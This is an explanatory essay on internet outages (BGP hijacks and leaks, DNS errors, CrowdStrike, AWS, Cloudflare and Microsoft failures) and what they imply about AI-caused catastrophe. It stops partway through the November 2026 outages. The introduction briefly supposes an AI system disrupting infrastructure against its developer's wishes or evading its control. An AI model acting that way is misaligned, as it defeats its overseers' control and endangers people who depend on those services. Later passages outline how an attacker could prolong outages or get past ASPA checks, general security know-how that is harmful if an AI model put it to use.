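# What the record of large internet outages says about AI-caused catastrophe

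## How the internet fails, and what would count as a catastrophe

An internet outage is a period when a network or online service is unavailable to many of its users. Large outages are common. Routing mistakes, faulty software updates, broken cables, power cuts and attacks have disconnected companies, regions or whole countries, usually for hours and occasionally for weeks. Investigators have traced few deaths to these outages.

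People now cite that history when they argue about the risks of artificial intelligence. Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe by disrupting digital infrastructure, whether because an attacker directs it to, because it acts against its developer's wishes, or because it makes a mistake while running a network. Some people take the low death toll of past outages as a sign that such disruption would not be catastrophic. Others answer that those outages were short and mostly accidental, so they are weak evidence about a capable attacker who keeps systems down. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how the internet works and a definition of catastrophe.

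### How a request travels

Suppose someone in Lisbon uses a phone to open a German shop's website, which runs on rented computers in Virginia. The phone has only the site's name, say example.de, and needs a numerical address, which the Domain Name System (DNS) supplies. The phone sends the name to a resolver, a lookup server run by an internet provider or another company. The resolver queries the servers of DENIC, the registry for all names ending in .de, to find out which servers hold the shop's DNS records, then gets the address from those servers.

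A fault in DNS can therefore make a site unreachable even when every cable and computer behind it works. On 5 May 2026, DENIC published broken cryptographic signatures, which resolvers use to check whether an answer is genuine, and millions of .de names became unreachable. Cloudflare, an American company that delivers websites and runs a large public resolver, reduced the effect on its own users by giving them expired stored answers.

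Once the phone has the address, it splits its request into small packets and sends them. No central exchange directs them. The internet consists of autonomous systems, which are networks that each belong to one organisation, such as an internet provider or a large company, and follow one routing policy. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly survey from the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts their number at about 77,900. Roughly 66,500 of them carry only their own traffic, while the remaining 11,400 also carry traffic for others.

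Autonomous systems exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each one announces to its neighbours the prefixes, or blocks of addresses, that it can reach. If the new route is better than those a neighbour already holds, the neighbour stores it and announces it onward with itself as the next step. When an autonomous system withdraws a route, its neighbours switch to the best alternative they have stored, or pass the withdrawal along if they have none, so traffic can get around a broken link without central control.

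Mistakes also spread through BGP. The routing table for IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, contains about 1.05 million prefixes. APNIC points out that nothing in BGP restrains networks that flood it with changes. The protocol might even amplify these changes. A router that receives updates faster than it can process them falls behind, and may then advertise routes that no longer exist or send packets in a loop until they expire.

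To reach Virginia, the packets cross the Atlantic by undersea cable. ITU's *When digital systems fail* (2026), a summary of a meeting at the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports that over 99% of international data travels this way and that there are nearly 600 active and planned cable systems. Around 200 cable faults occur each year.

The request ends in a data centre, where the shop rents capacity from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. This part of the internet is more centralised. According to Good Apocalypse Guide's *What if the internet went down?*, a newsletter essay on the fragility of the British internet, about half of the world's data centres are in the United States, and Northern Virginia alone has 14% of global capacity. Thousands of otherwise unrelated businesses can depend on one provider's software or one cluster of buildings. When that shared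 component breaks, they all stop together, which engineers call a common-mode failure. In a cascading failure, by contrast, each broken part overloads or disables the next, as when traffic from a cut cable swamps the remaining cables. Every device along the way, from the phone mast to the server, also needs electricity.

### The internet and the machines that run the grid

Power and water systems are mostly separate from the internet, although discussions of internet collapse often treat them as parts of one system. Industrial control systems operate the breakers in a substation and the pumps in a waterworks. They consist of small dedicated computers that read sensors and move switches or valves, and control-room software that supervises those computers. Utilities commonly connect this equipment over private links, so if BGP failed across a whole continent, most of these controllers would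 keep working, although staff might lose email, remote maintenance and some of the data they use for planning.

Live Science's *Could there ever be a worldwide internet outage?* shows how easily an internet outage can be confused with a catastrophe. Most of the article explains why the internet is hard to bring down, but it then warns, without explaining how, that an outage could shut off power grids and traffic management "indefinitely". Good Apocalypse Guide is much gloomier about the internet, but its view of the power grid fits the engineering better. It expects the electricity supply to survive the loss of the internet, and sees more danger of a grid failure taking down the internet than of the reverse.

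Some utilities weaken this separation by connecting control equipment to their office networks or leaving it reachable from outside. In 2015, Russian hackers got into Ukraine's grid and cut power to hundreds of thousands of people. But those attackers needed a working internet to get in. An attack on control systems has different victims from an internet outage and requires different repairs, so a long record of surviving outages is weak evidence about such attacks.

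### What takes networks down

Cloudflare has an unusually wide view of disruptions because its network spans more than 330 cities and carries over a fifth of web traffic. Its latest quarterly review, *What Took the Internet Offline in Q3 2026* (2026), covers July to September. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare records 49 global internet disruptions in Q3* that governments ordered 19 of the 49 disruptions, power failures caused 14 and natural disasters caused five. The other eleven fell outside these categories. The quarter's incidents also included a cable cut in Guyana and a cooling failure at a data centre in Phoenix.

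Shutdowns, which are outages that a government orders, are the largest category in the table, but 18 of the 19 were in Iraq, which switched off access for 15 to 90 minutes at a time during national exams to prevent cheating. A power failure at an interconnection site in Honduras shows more about how networks break. It hit at least eleven major providers at once and cut the country's web traffic by 63% for about three hours.

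About 30 of the 49 disruptions ended within three hours. Lagonsin reports that 14 ended in under an hour and 16 in under three hours, and the 16 cannot include the 14, because 18 Iraqi shutdowns alone lasted 90 minutes or less. Some disruptions lasted days. An earthquake in Colombia damaged fibre lines and disrupted service for four and a half days, and Ethiopia's Tigray region lost all of its traffic for ten days during renewed fighting.

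These counts have limits as evidence. Cloudflare describes its quarterly summaries as incomplete, since it finds disruptions by looking for unusual drops in its own traffic. It also treats breakdowns at the big cloud companies separately from the loss of a network, so some of the most expensive failures of recent years would hardly register in a table like this one. The mix of causes also changes. Ohlsen's *Natural disasters and government interference* reports that in the previous quarter, Sudan's exam shutdowns were the most frequent disruption and a typhoon near Guam caused the longest. The counts do show that partial failure is routine and that somebody usually fixes it the same day.

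### Three levels of severity

People who argue about whether AI could cause a "catastrophe" through infrastructure may be thinking of events that differ in size by a factor of millions.

The lowest threshold for a catastrophe in common use comes from legislation. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. According to the copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), harm is catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". A frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, must materially contribute to the incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological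 or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

The number 50 has no deep basis. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, had 100. An amendment to New York's RAISE Act made the same change, replacing a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries with one of more than 50, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A low figure makes sense in a disclosure law, which aims to get companies to report trouble early.

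Two higher levels matter more for this question. One is a disaster that kills tens of thousands of people, on the scale of a major earthquake. The other is a global catastrophe, defined here as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people.

Ordinary outages already cost more than the statutory threshold of $1 billion. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost businesses several billion dollars, and AI played no part in it. ITU's summary puts the direct losses from a one-day worldwide outage at around $29 billion. If those losses built up evenly through the day, they would reach $1 billion in about 50 minutes. Whether a court would count such losses under SB 53 is less clear. The act's definition of property includes intangible property but does not mention lost revenue, which is a large part of what an outage costs. The earlier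 draft had "damage to rights in money or property", which seems to fit lost money more easily.

Even with that doubt, the likelihood of an AI-caused catastrophe depends heavily on how much harm counts as one. A cyberattack by an AI system that does a billion dollars of damage would be unsurprising, given what accidents have done, but a death toll of 800 million would be unlike anything in the history of computing. Expecting AI to cause a catastrophe of the statutory kind is therefore consistent with thinking that a global catastrophe by this route is very unlikely.

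### The two arguments

The optimistic case starts from engineering. George Cybenko, a professor of engineering at Dartmouth College whom Live Science interviewed, considers a worldwide failure possible but highly unlikely, because the internet's designers built variety and independence into it from the start and because local networks can keep working when the global one does not. William Dutton of the Oxford Internet Institute stresses how fast people restore service, and thinks that growth makes the network stronger. Neither of them was discussing AI. The resilience argument extends their reasoning to it:

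1. Large parts of the internet have failed many times, through accidents, disasters, government orders and attacks.
2. Those failures killed few people.
3. The toll stayed low for lasting reasons: traffic takes other routes, engineers repair faults quickly, and essential services have fallbacks, such as paper records or a second phone network.
4. Those reasons would still hold if AI caused the failure, including if it did so deliberately.
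5. AI could cause a catastrophe through infrastructure only by way of failures like these.
6. So the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe through infrastructure is low.

Anyone can check the first two premises against the historical record. The third depends on why each toll was low, since luck would produce the same numbers for a while. Most of the dispute is about the fourth. A hospital generator with two days of fuel works in every six-hour power cut, but a thousand such successes don't show what would happen on the third day of a longer one. The fifth premise is easy to overlook, and it fails if an attacker can directly attack a grid's control systems while the internet stays up.

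Some evidence also goes against Dutton's point about growth. APNIC finds that the network is becoming more centralised as it grows, with the average path between autonomous systems getting shorter. Nobody seems to know how much damage the network could absorb. A British parliamentary committee, quoted in Good Apocalypse Guide, judged an immediate wholesale disconnection of the country "implausible" but thought the network could reach a tipping point where rerouting fails because the remaining routes are too small for the traffic.

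The opposing argument takes the form of a causal chain:

1. **Initial failure.** Something breaks, or someone breaks it.
2. **Wide spread.** The failure reaches many networks, services or countries, through a shared component or by cascading.
3. **Long duration.** Repair takes weeks or months, or an attacker undoes each repair.
4. **Loss of vital services.** Water, food, power, medical care or emergency calls stop, and the fallbacks run out.
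5. **Deaths.** People die in large numbers for want of those services.
6. **Failure to recover.** Society cannot restore the services before the deaths reach catastrophic scale.

There is evidence for parts of this chain. In its summary, ITU attributes up to 89% of the digital disruption that follows natural hazards to secondary ripple effects, and estimates that up to ten times as many people are affected as were exposed to the original event. Vital services have also been lost on a small scale. In 2012, thieves looking for copper cut a fibre-optic cable in Scotland, and communities in the north-west Highlands and Western Isles lost their phones, their cash machines and the ability to call an ambulance. *When digital systems fail*, an expert report from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and its partners, calls an escalating failure of critical digital systems,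 or "digital pandemic", plausible. A plausible scenario may still be unlikely. ITU, a partner in the work, says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction, and a scenario can be well worth preparing for at odds of one in a thousand.

More severe outcomes require more of the chain to hold. An initial failure that spreads can be enough to cause a billion dollars of damage. Tens of thousands of deaths require every link up to the deaths themselves, and a global catastrophe requires the whole chain. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the initial failure multiplied by the probability of each later link, given that the earlier ones have happened. Initial failures are close to certain, so the result depends mostly on the other five links. If each had a one-in-ten chance, the product would be one in 100,000; at one in two, it would be about 3%. The lower figures seem more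 plausible for accidents, since whatever makes a failure spread need not make it last. But an attacker could choose a target because its failure would both spread and last, and the later links would then all be likely.

The sections that follow test these links in order, beginning with the routing errors that have cut off networks and countries.

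## Routing errors that cut off networks and countries

A router running BGP accepts what its neighbours announce unless its operator has set up a check. One network can therefore claim another's addresses, by accident or on purpose, and the claim can spread around the world in minutes. Routing errors have spread widely this way, but even the worst resulting outages lasted only about a day for most customers.

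### How Pakistan Telecom took YouTube's traffic

An IPv4 address is 32 bits long, and people write it as four numbers. The number after the slash in a prefix is how many leading bits all addresses in the block share, so a larger number means a smaller block. A /22 contains 1,024 addresses and a /24 contains 256. When a router has two routes that cover the same address, it uses the one with the longer prefix, regardless of who announced it or how far away they are. This lets a company announce one large block and still send traffic for a small part of it to a different office. But anyone who announces a small piece of someone else's block also tends to receive the traffic for that piece.

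In February 2008, YouTube announced the prefix 208.65.152.0/22, which runs from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255. Pakistan's government ordered the country's providers to block the site over a video it considered anti-Islamic. Pakistan Telecom complied by announcing 208.65.153.0/24, a quarter of YouTube's block, and discarding the traffic that arrived. According to *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by RIPE NCC, the European address registry, all three addresses that DNS gave for youtube.com were in that quarter.

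Pakistan Telecom meant the route for Pakistan only, but it also sent the route to its international provider, PCCW Global, which passed it on without checking it. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* reconstructs the spread from more than 250 BGP connections. Of the networks observed, 97 carried the false route, and all of them had it less than two minutes after it appeared in Asia at 18:47:45 UTC. The article estimates that a little over two-thirds of the internet saw it. YouTube's own /22 stayed in routing tables throughout, but routers used the false /24 because it was more specific.

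At 20:07 YouTube announced 208.65.153.0/24 itself. Its prefix was now the same length as Pakistan Telecom's, so routers chose between the two routes on other criteria, such as the number of networks along the path, and about 40 providers dropped the false route. At 20:18 YouTube also announced the two halves of the /24, 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25. Routers that accepted these routes chose them over Pakistan Telecom's because routers prefer longer prefixes, and another 25 providers switched. But many networks ignore prefixes longer than /24 to keep their tables small, so YouTube could not have won back all of its traffic alone. RIPE NCC later found that 105 of the networks that feed its monitoring system had YouTube's /24 and only 21 had the /25. The hijack ended at about 21:00, after two and a quarter hours, when PCCW withdrew the false route.

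### Errors that divert traffic

The first major failure of this type came in April 1997 and is named after AS7007, the network responsible. Madory (2023), in *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents*, explains that a software bug made one router announce a large part of the internet's addresses as its own, in small blocks that other routers preferred to the genuine routes. Much of the internet's traffic then flowed to AS7007, which could not handle it and dropped it. The operators disconnected the router, but the false routes kept circulating among other networks, so the disruption continued. Similar leaks from Turkey in 2004, China in 2010 and Malaysia in 2015 each lasted less than an hour.

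In those cases a network claimed to be the destination, but a network can also wrongly insert itself along the route. On 12 November 2018 MainOne, a Nigerian provider, sent its own providers routes to Google that it should not have shared. China Telecom accepted them without filtering and a Russian carrier probably did the same, as Cloudflare's *How a Nigerian ISP Accidentally Knocked Google Offline* (2018) recounts. A London user's request could travel through Russia, China and Nigeria before reaching Google, and the volume of traffic overwhelmed the networks on that path. Google was unreachable for many people for 74 minutes.

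The best-known leak since then began in June 2019 at DQE Communications, a small provider in Pennsylvania. DQE used a "BGP optimizer", software meant to improve performance by splitting prefixes into smaller ones, so that a network can steer its own traffic more finely. One of Cloudflare's blocks, 104.20.0.0/20, became two /21s. These routes should never have left DQE's network, but DQE sent them to a customer, the steel company Allegheny Technologies. Allegheny sent them to its other provider, Verizon, which announced them to the rest of the internet. The Register's *BGP super-blunder* puts the leak at more than 20,000 prefixes, about 2% of the internet, and its duration at nearly three hours. Traffic for Amazon, Facebook and Cloudflare went towards Allegheny's connection, and Cloudflare lost about 15% of its global traffic at the peak.

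Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet* describes how its engineers struggled to reach DQE or Verizon early in the American morning, then got through by phone to someone at DQE who could end the leak by stopping the announcements. Verizon could have ended the leak by itself, but it had not replied to Cloudflare's emails and calls more than eight hours after the leak began.

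Cloudflare caused a route leak on 22 January 2026. An automated change to a router in Miami deleted a list of prefixes from a rule about which routes to announce. Without the list, the rule matched every internal route, and the router began advertising itself as a path for other companies' traffic, including Meta's. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) reports congestion between Miami and Atlanta and about 12 gigabits per second of discarded traffic at the peak. An operator reversed the change by hand after 25 minutes.

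### Errors that disable a provider's own core

Other routing failures break the core of a provider's network rather than sending traffic to the wrong place. The provider's customers lose service, and nobody outside the provider can do much about it.

CenturyLink, an American company that carries much of the traffic between other networks, had such a failure on 30 August 2020. It sent its routers a faulty filtering rule, of a kind used to block attacks, and the rule blocked BGP itself. When a router applied the rule, it lost its BGP connections, which also removed the rule. The router then reconnected, received the rule again and repeated the cycle. The outage lasted about five hours, and Cloudflare measured a 3.5% fall in global internet traffic. Some customers tried to move their traffic off CenturyLink by withdrawing their routes, but CenturyLink kept announcing them. At CenturyLink's request,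 other large carriers disconnected from it while its engineers cleared the rule.

Engineers had seen a loop like this before. In *Famous operational issues*, a post to a network operators' mailing list, Compton (2021) quotes the routing engineer Job Snijders on an experiment by RIPE NCC and Duke University. The researchers sent an unusual but valid announcement, and some Cisco routers corrupted it as they passed it on. Neighbouring routers treated the corrupted message as an error and closed the connection. When the connection came back, the Cisco routers sent the same message again. In 2015 the internet's standards body changed the rules for handling such errors so that one bad message would no longer bring down a connection.

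On 4 October 2021, Facebook engineers ran a maintenance command to measure spare capacity on the network linking the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of the data centres, and a bug kept an auditing tool from blocking it. Facebook had designed its DNS servers to withdraw their own BGP routes if they lost contact with the data centres, assuming that a server in that state was faulty. All of the servers lost contact at once and withdrew their routes, so Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which together had more than three billion users, were unreachable for over six hours. The outage also cut off the engineers' usual remote access and disabled many of their internal tools, so Facebook sent people to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down.

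Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, had a longer outage on 8 July 2022. During an upgrade, staff removed a filter that limited how many routes reached the core routers. The extra routes overwhelmed those routers, and more than 12 million customers lost mobile and internet service, most of them for about 26 hours. Debit payments failed across the country. The management network that engineers use to control the equipment ran over the same core, and many of the staff fixing the problem relied on Rogers phones. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

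On 8 November 2023, a safety mechanism took down the network of Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company, which has about ten million customers. After a software upgrade at an exchange run by its parent company, a surge of routing information reached Optus and exceeded a preset limit on about 90 routers, which disconnected themselves to avoid overload. Optus had left the limits at the manufacturer's default. Technicians had to visit sites to reconnect or restart equipment, and some customers waited about 14 hours. The Australian Government describes a "national whole-of-network outage" that also affected public health and safety infrastructure. More than 2,000 people could not reach the emergency number. The Optus fault that officials later linked to deaths was a separate one, in September 2025.

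The clearest recent example occurred on 23 July 2026, when Microsoft was preparing to repair one optical device in its West US cloud region. *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, quotes Microsoft's review of the outage. Software for identifying the equipment affected by a repair wrongly included every device carrying traffic out of one data centre. A safety check then approved the job because it tested the devices one at a time, without checking whether any path would remain if all of them were removed. Microsoft's automated recovery system detected the failure and repeatedly tried to undo it, but it needed the connection that the change had removed.

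For five hours, no traffic could enter or leave the region, although services that ran entirely inside it kept working. Cooter (2026), in *Microsoft's Californian outage*, reports that engineers identified the issue within the first hour, so most of the outage was spent on repairs. The diagnosis was still difficult, because the physical links looked healthy and, from outside, the failure resembled a routing problem in other companies' networks.

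Private networks can fail in a similar way. In November 2026 a flood of test messages, reportedly from two new routers, overwhelmed the US Federal Aviation Administration's internal network. Udinmwen (2026), in *The US grounded all domestic flights for four hours*, notes that the resulting grounding was only the second nationwide one since the attacks of September 2001. The failure involved no false BGP route, and the internet was working normally.

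The diversions described above ended in about three hours or less, while the core failures lasted from about five hours to more than a day. One reason core failures last longer is that engineers may lose the network they need for the repair. This happened at Facebook, Rogers and Microsoft, and a company without remote access has to send people to its buildings. Another reason is that fewer people can help. Only Rogers could restart its own network, whereas PCCW could end the YouTube hijack and any network could have filtered it.

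Repairs can also be slow when engineers have full access. On 20 February 2026 a cleanup program at Cloudflare sent a database query with a missing value, and the database returned every prefix that customers had entrusted to the company instead of the few due for removal. The program began deleting them all. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of the total, disappeared from the internet before an engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes. Restoring most of them was fairly simple, and some customers did it themselves through Cloudflare's website. About 300 had also lost their settings, which engineers had to send again to every machine in the global network. The repair took several times as long as the deletion, though the post is inconsistent about the outage's total length. It gives six hours and seven minutes,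 but its timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, an hour less.

### What the defences stop

Operators have two old defences against false routes. The first is a route filter, a list of the prefixes that a provider will accept from a customer. Providers can build these lists from public databases where networks register their routes. A filter at PCCW would have stopped the YouTube hijack, and the list would have been short, since Pakistan Telecom announced or carried fewer than 1,000 prefixes in 2008. This defence fails when a provider doesn't use filters, as Verizon didn't in 2019, or when the database is wrong.

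The second is a prefix limit, which closes a BGP connection if the neighbour announces more than a set number of prefixes. A limit would have stopped the flood of routes that reached Verizon from Allegheny, but not the single prefix that Pakistan Telecom announced. A badly chosen limit can also cause an outage, as it did at Optus, where the routers cut off the company's own customers. Filters and limits are private settings, so outsiders cannot easily count how many networks use them.

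A newer defence, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), uses cryptography. The holder of a prefix publishes a signed record, called a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), stating which autonomous system may originate the prefix and the maximum prefix length that routers should accept. Other networks can check incoming routes against these records and reject those that conflict, a practice called route origin validation. It would have caught Pakistan Telecom's route, which had the wrong origin, and the two /21s that DQE made from Cloudflare's /20, because Cloudflare had signed that block for a maximum length of 20.

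Two hijacks of the same Twitter prefix provide a rough natural experiment on whether ROAs limit the spread of false routes. Telecoms companies in Myanmar in 2021 and Russia in 2022 tried to block Twitter at home and, like Pakistan Telecom, leaked the false route abroad. Twitter had published no ROA for the prefix before the first hijack but had one by the second, which spread much less far.

Origin validation misses any false route that ends at the right network. MainOne's leaked routes did lead to Google, but by a roundabout path. Internet Society's *Beyond Their Intended Scope* analyses a leak of 31,258 routes that lasted up to 20 minutes, which origin validation could not have limited for the same reason. An attacker can exploit this gap by forging a path that ends with the victim's own network number.

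Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) closes much of the gap. Each network signs a list of the providers it pays to carry its traffic, and other networks use these lists to check whether a path fits those commercial relationships. Legitimate routes go up from customers to providers, may cross between two equals, and then go down to customers. A route that goes down to a customer and back up to another provider is a leak. This happened in 2019, when Allegheny passed routes from one provider to another. If DQE had published a list of its providers, Verizon could have seen that Allegheny wasn't on it. APNIC (2026) points out that partial adoption helps, because a network further along can still reject a leak that its neighbours let through. An attacker can get around ASPA by adding a genuine provider to a forged path, but the longer path attracts less traffic, and the method works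 only if that provider hasn't published a list of its own.

Adoption is very uneven, but signing is well advanced. Madory and Snijders (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, report that ROAs first covered most IPv4 routes on 1 May 2024, and Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* puts coverage at about two-thirds in July 2026. China, long the largest holdout, signed the vast majority of its routes in a few weeks, according to Kentik, a network-monitoring company.

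Fewer networks check other networks' routes than sign their own. According to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), this is because publishing a record is low-risk, whereas rejecting routes might cut off legitimate traffic. Big carriers matter most because a false route has to pass through some of them to reach the whole world. More of them now reject invalid routes. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that Sparkle, a global carrier, began doing so in February 2026, joining Deutsche Telekom and Bell Canada.

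ASPA is at a much earlier stage. The number of networks with a signed provider list rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, or about 0.5% of all networks, according to APNIC's *RPKI’s 2025 year in review* (2026). By July 2026 the share was about 2.5%, according to Ipregistry. All five regional address registries should support the lists by the end of 2026, but APNIC finds that few networks use them to check routes so far.

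The incidents fit these numbers. Madory finds that large leaks with a false origin have become less frequent, and credits the automated filters that big networks now use. Leaks along the path continue. The monitoring firm Qrator Labs counted seven global route leaks and one global hijack in the first quarter of 2026, according to Noction, the company that made the optimizer in the 2019 incident.

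None of these cryptographic checks would have helped Facebook, Rogers or Microsoft, because those companies were entitled to announce or withdraw the routes involved. The mistakes were in their own equipment and procedures.

### Why most repairs took hours

Diversions are easy to trace because every BGP route lists the networks it has passed through, and RIPE NCC and others record routes from hundreds of vantage points. In 2008 anyone looking at those records could see that Pakistan Telecom had originated the false route and PCCW had passed it on. To end a diversion, someone had to withdraw or filter the false route, and in most cases any of several companies could do so. No equipment had broken, so traffic returned to its old path within minutes of the fix.

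Routing errors are fixed quickly only when somebody notices them. Madory describes how China Telecom wrongly carried some of the world's traffic to Verizon's Asia-Pacific network through mainland China for more than two years. The traffic still arrived, so few people had reason to look. The errors that get fixed quickly are therefore those that cause obvious disruption, which are also the ones that matter for a catastrophe.

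Refusing false routes should also work fairly well against an attacker who diverts traffic on purpose. A hijacker needs at least one neighbouring network to pass its routes on, and that network can refuse, as PCCW eventually did. An attacker who broke into several networks at once would take longer to stop, but investigators could still trace each false route to a network that others could disconnect.

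Core failures are less reassuring. Rogers needed about a day to recover from an outage that nobody was trying to prolong, and spent more than half of that time finding the cause. An intruder who controlled a provider's management systems could cause the same failure, erase the settings engineers need for the repair, and break the network again when it came back. The repair time would depend on whether engineers could shut the intruder out and rebuild from clean copies, which they didn't have to do in any of these accidents.

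## Failures of shared software, cloud services and cables

The Rogers and Optus outages cut off only those companies' own customers, but a single fault in widely used software can stop thousands of organisations at once. How long the disruption lasts depends largely on how much work each repair takes.

### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that businesses install to detect intruders. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error crashes the whole computer instead of a single program. CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon new detection rules. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty rules file to Windows computers around the world.

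CrowdStrike later explained that one rule in the file checked the 21st item in a list, but Falcon supplied only 20 items. The program read past the end of the list into memory it wasn't allowed to access, and Windows crashed. Earlier rules of the same type never needed the 21st item, so nobody noticed the mismatch. CrowdStrike's checking software didn't catch it either, because it was written for a list of 21. The company sent rules files to all customers at once, so the crash could not show up in a small group first.

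CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them were at airlines, banks and hospitals, so the disruption was far out of proportion to their number.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Falcon loads while Windows is starting, so most of those computers crashed again before they could download a correction. Repeated restarts fixed some, but for many others a technician had to start the computer in a restricted mode, delete the file and restart. Where a company had encrypted its disks, the technician also needed a 48-digit key for each machine, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had crashed too. At 15 minutes per machine, 8.5 million repairs would take technicians about two million hours.

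Thousands of IT departments did this work in parallel, so it took days instead of months. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its customers' Windows machines were back online by 25 July, and about 99% by 29 July. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million.

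### Why cloud failures outlast their causes

Cloud services depend on one another, so a fault in one can leave others malfunctioning even after engineers fix the original problem. This happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025. The fault was in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to keep their records.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces the failure to the software that manages DynamoDB's DNS records. Several copies of a program install lists of current addresses. One copy was running very slowly and installed an old list over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the list that had just been installed. This left DynamoDB's name in the Northern Virginia region with no addresses. The automated system could not correct this, so engineers restored the addresses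 by hand. DynamoDB was working again after just under three hours.

The region took another twelve hours to recover. AWS rents out virtual computers that run on its physical servers. A control program tracks those servers by renewing a short lease with each one, which requires DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. Virtual computers that customers were already renting kept running, but the program could not start new ones on servers without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew all the expired leases at once, and there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited new work and restarted parts of the control program to clear the queues.

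Another backlog then delayed the network settings for newly started computers. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among computers, repeatedly removed machines that failed health checks and restored them when they passed, causing connection errors until the afternoon. Engineers gradually relaxed the limits on new work through the afternoon, and some services still had stored data to process after that. Converge Digest, a technology news site, counted more than 75 affected AWS services.

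A service can stay overloaded after its original fault is gone because rejecting repeated requests uses capacity it needs to answer them. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 800. Rejecting a request takes a tenth of the work of answering one. If *a* requests arrive each second and the server is overloaded, it answers (10,000 − *a*) / 9 of them, or zero if *a* is above 10,000. During an outage, 800 new requests per second join the queue, and each waiting user's software retries at a fixed interval until it gets an answer.

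| Length of outage | Time between retries | Requests waiting at restart | Arrivals per second | Answers per second | Change in queue per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 8,000 | 2,400 | 844 | −44 |
| 60 seconds | 5 seconds | 48,000 | 10,400 | 0 | +800 |
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 48,000 | 1,600 | 933 | −133 |

With retries every five seconds, the server recovers by itself only if the outage lasts less than 12.5 seconds. After a one-minute outage, it uses all its capacity to reject requests, and the queue keeps growing even though the original fault is gone. Slower retries solve the problem, as does blocking most requests before they reach the server and letting more through as the queue shrinks. Engineers therefore often deliberately restore large services slowly. After a faulty configuration change disabled part of Microsoft's Azure cloud on 29 October 2025,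 Microsoft reloaded its settings and moved traffic back in stages. Boston University's *Microsoft 365 (Azure) Service Degraded* (2025), a notice to the university's users, describes the process as "gradual by design", to avoid overloading services as they recovered.

Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 was mainly a common-mode failure, though it included a smaller cascade. Cloudflare (2025) attributes it to a change in database permissions, which made a query return duplicate entries. The query produced a file listing traits that Cloudflare's software uses to distinguish automated traffic from people. The duplicates doubled the file's size, and the software crashed because it could handle at most 200 traits. Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes, so the error spread to machines throughout the network.

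Because only part of the database had the new permissions at first, some versions of the file were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This pattern initially led Cloudflare to suspect an attack, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack*. Engineers eventually stopped distributing the file and sent out an earlier version. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, but full recovery took nearly six, partly because customers who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's control panel overwhelmed it when it returned.

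The links between networks kept working throughout. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, found that affected sites were returning server errors, which means requests were reaching Cloudflare's machines but the machines could not process them. Rerouting traffic through BGP does not help with this kind of failure.

### The outages of November 2026

Four failures over five days in November 2026 led many people to suspect a common cause. The largest began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, when users around the world started losing access to Microsoft 365, which includes email, calendar and meeting services.

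In its final report on the outage, Microsoft (2026) blames a Windows defect that affected only the configuration of its email gateways, the servers through which traffic enters the service. The defect, introduced by an update in July, made parts of a program compete for the same resource, which used up a server's processor and memory under heavy load. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they focused on servers with fewer processor cores, where the problem is milder.

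The defect caused no visible harm for more than three months. On 12 November, traffic from Teams, the meeting service, moved to the email gateways at the busiest time of day in North America, while nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but its final report attributes it to planned maintenance. Microsoft says the gateways would normally have handled the load. Instead, some servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to healthy ones, and those failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateways were unresponsive.

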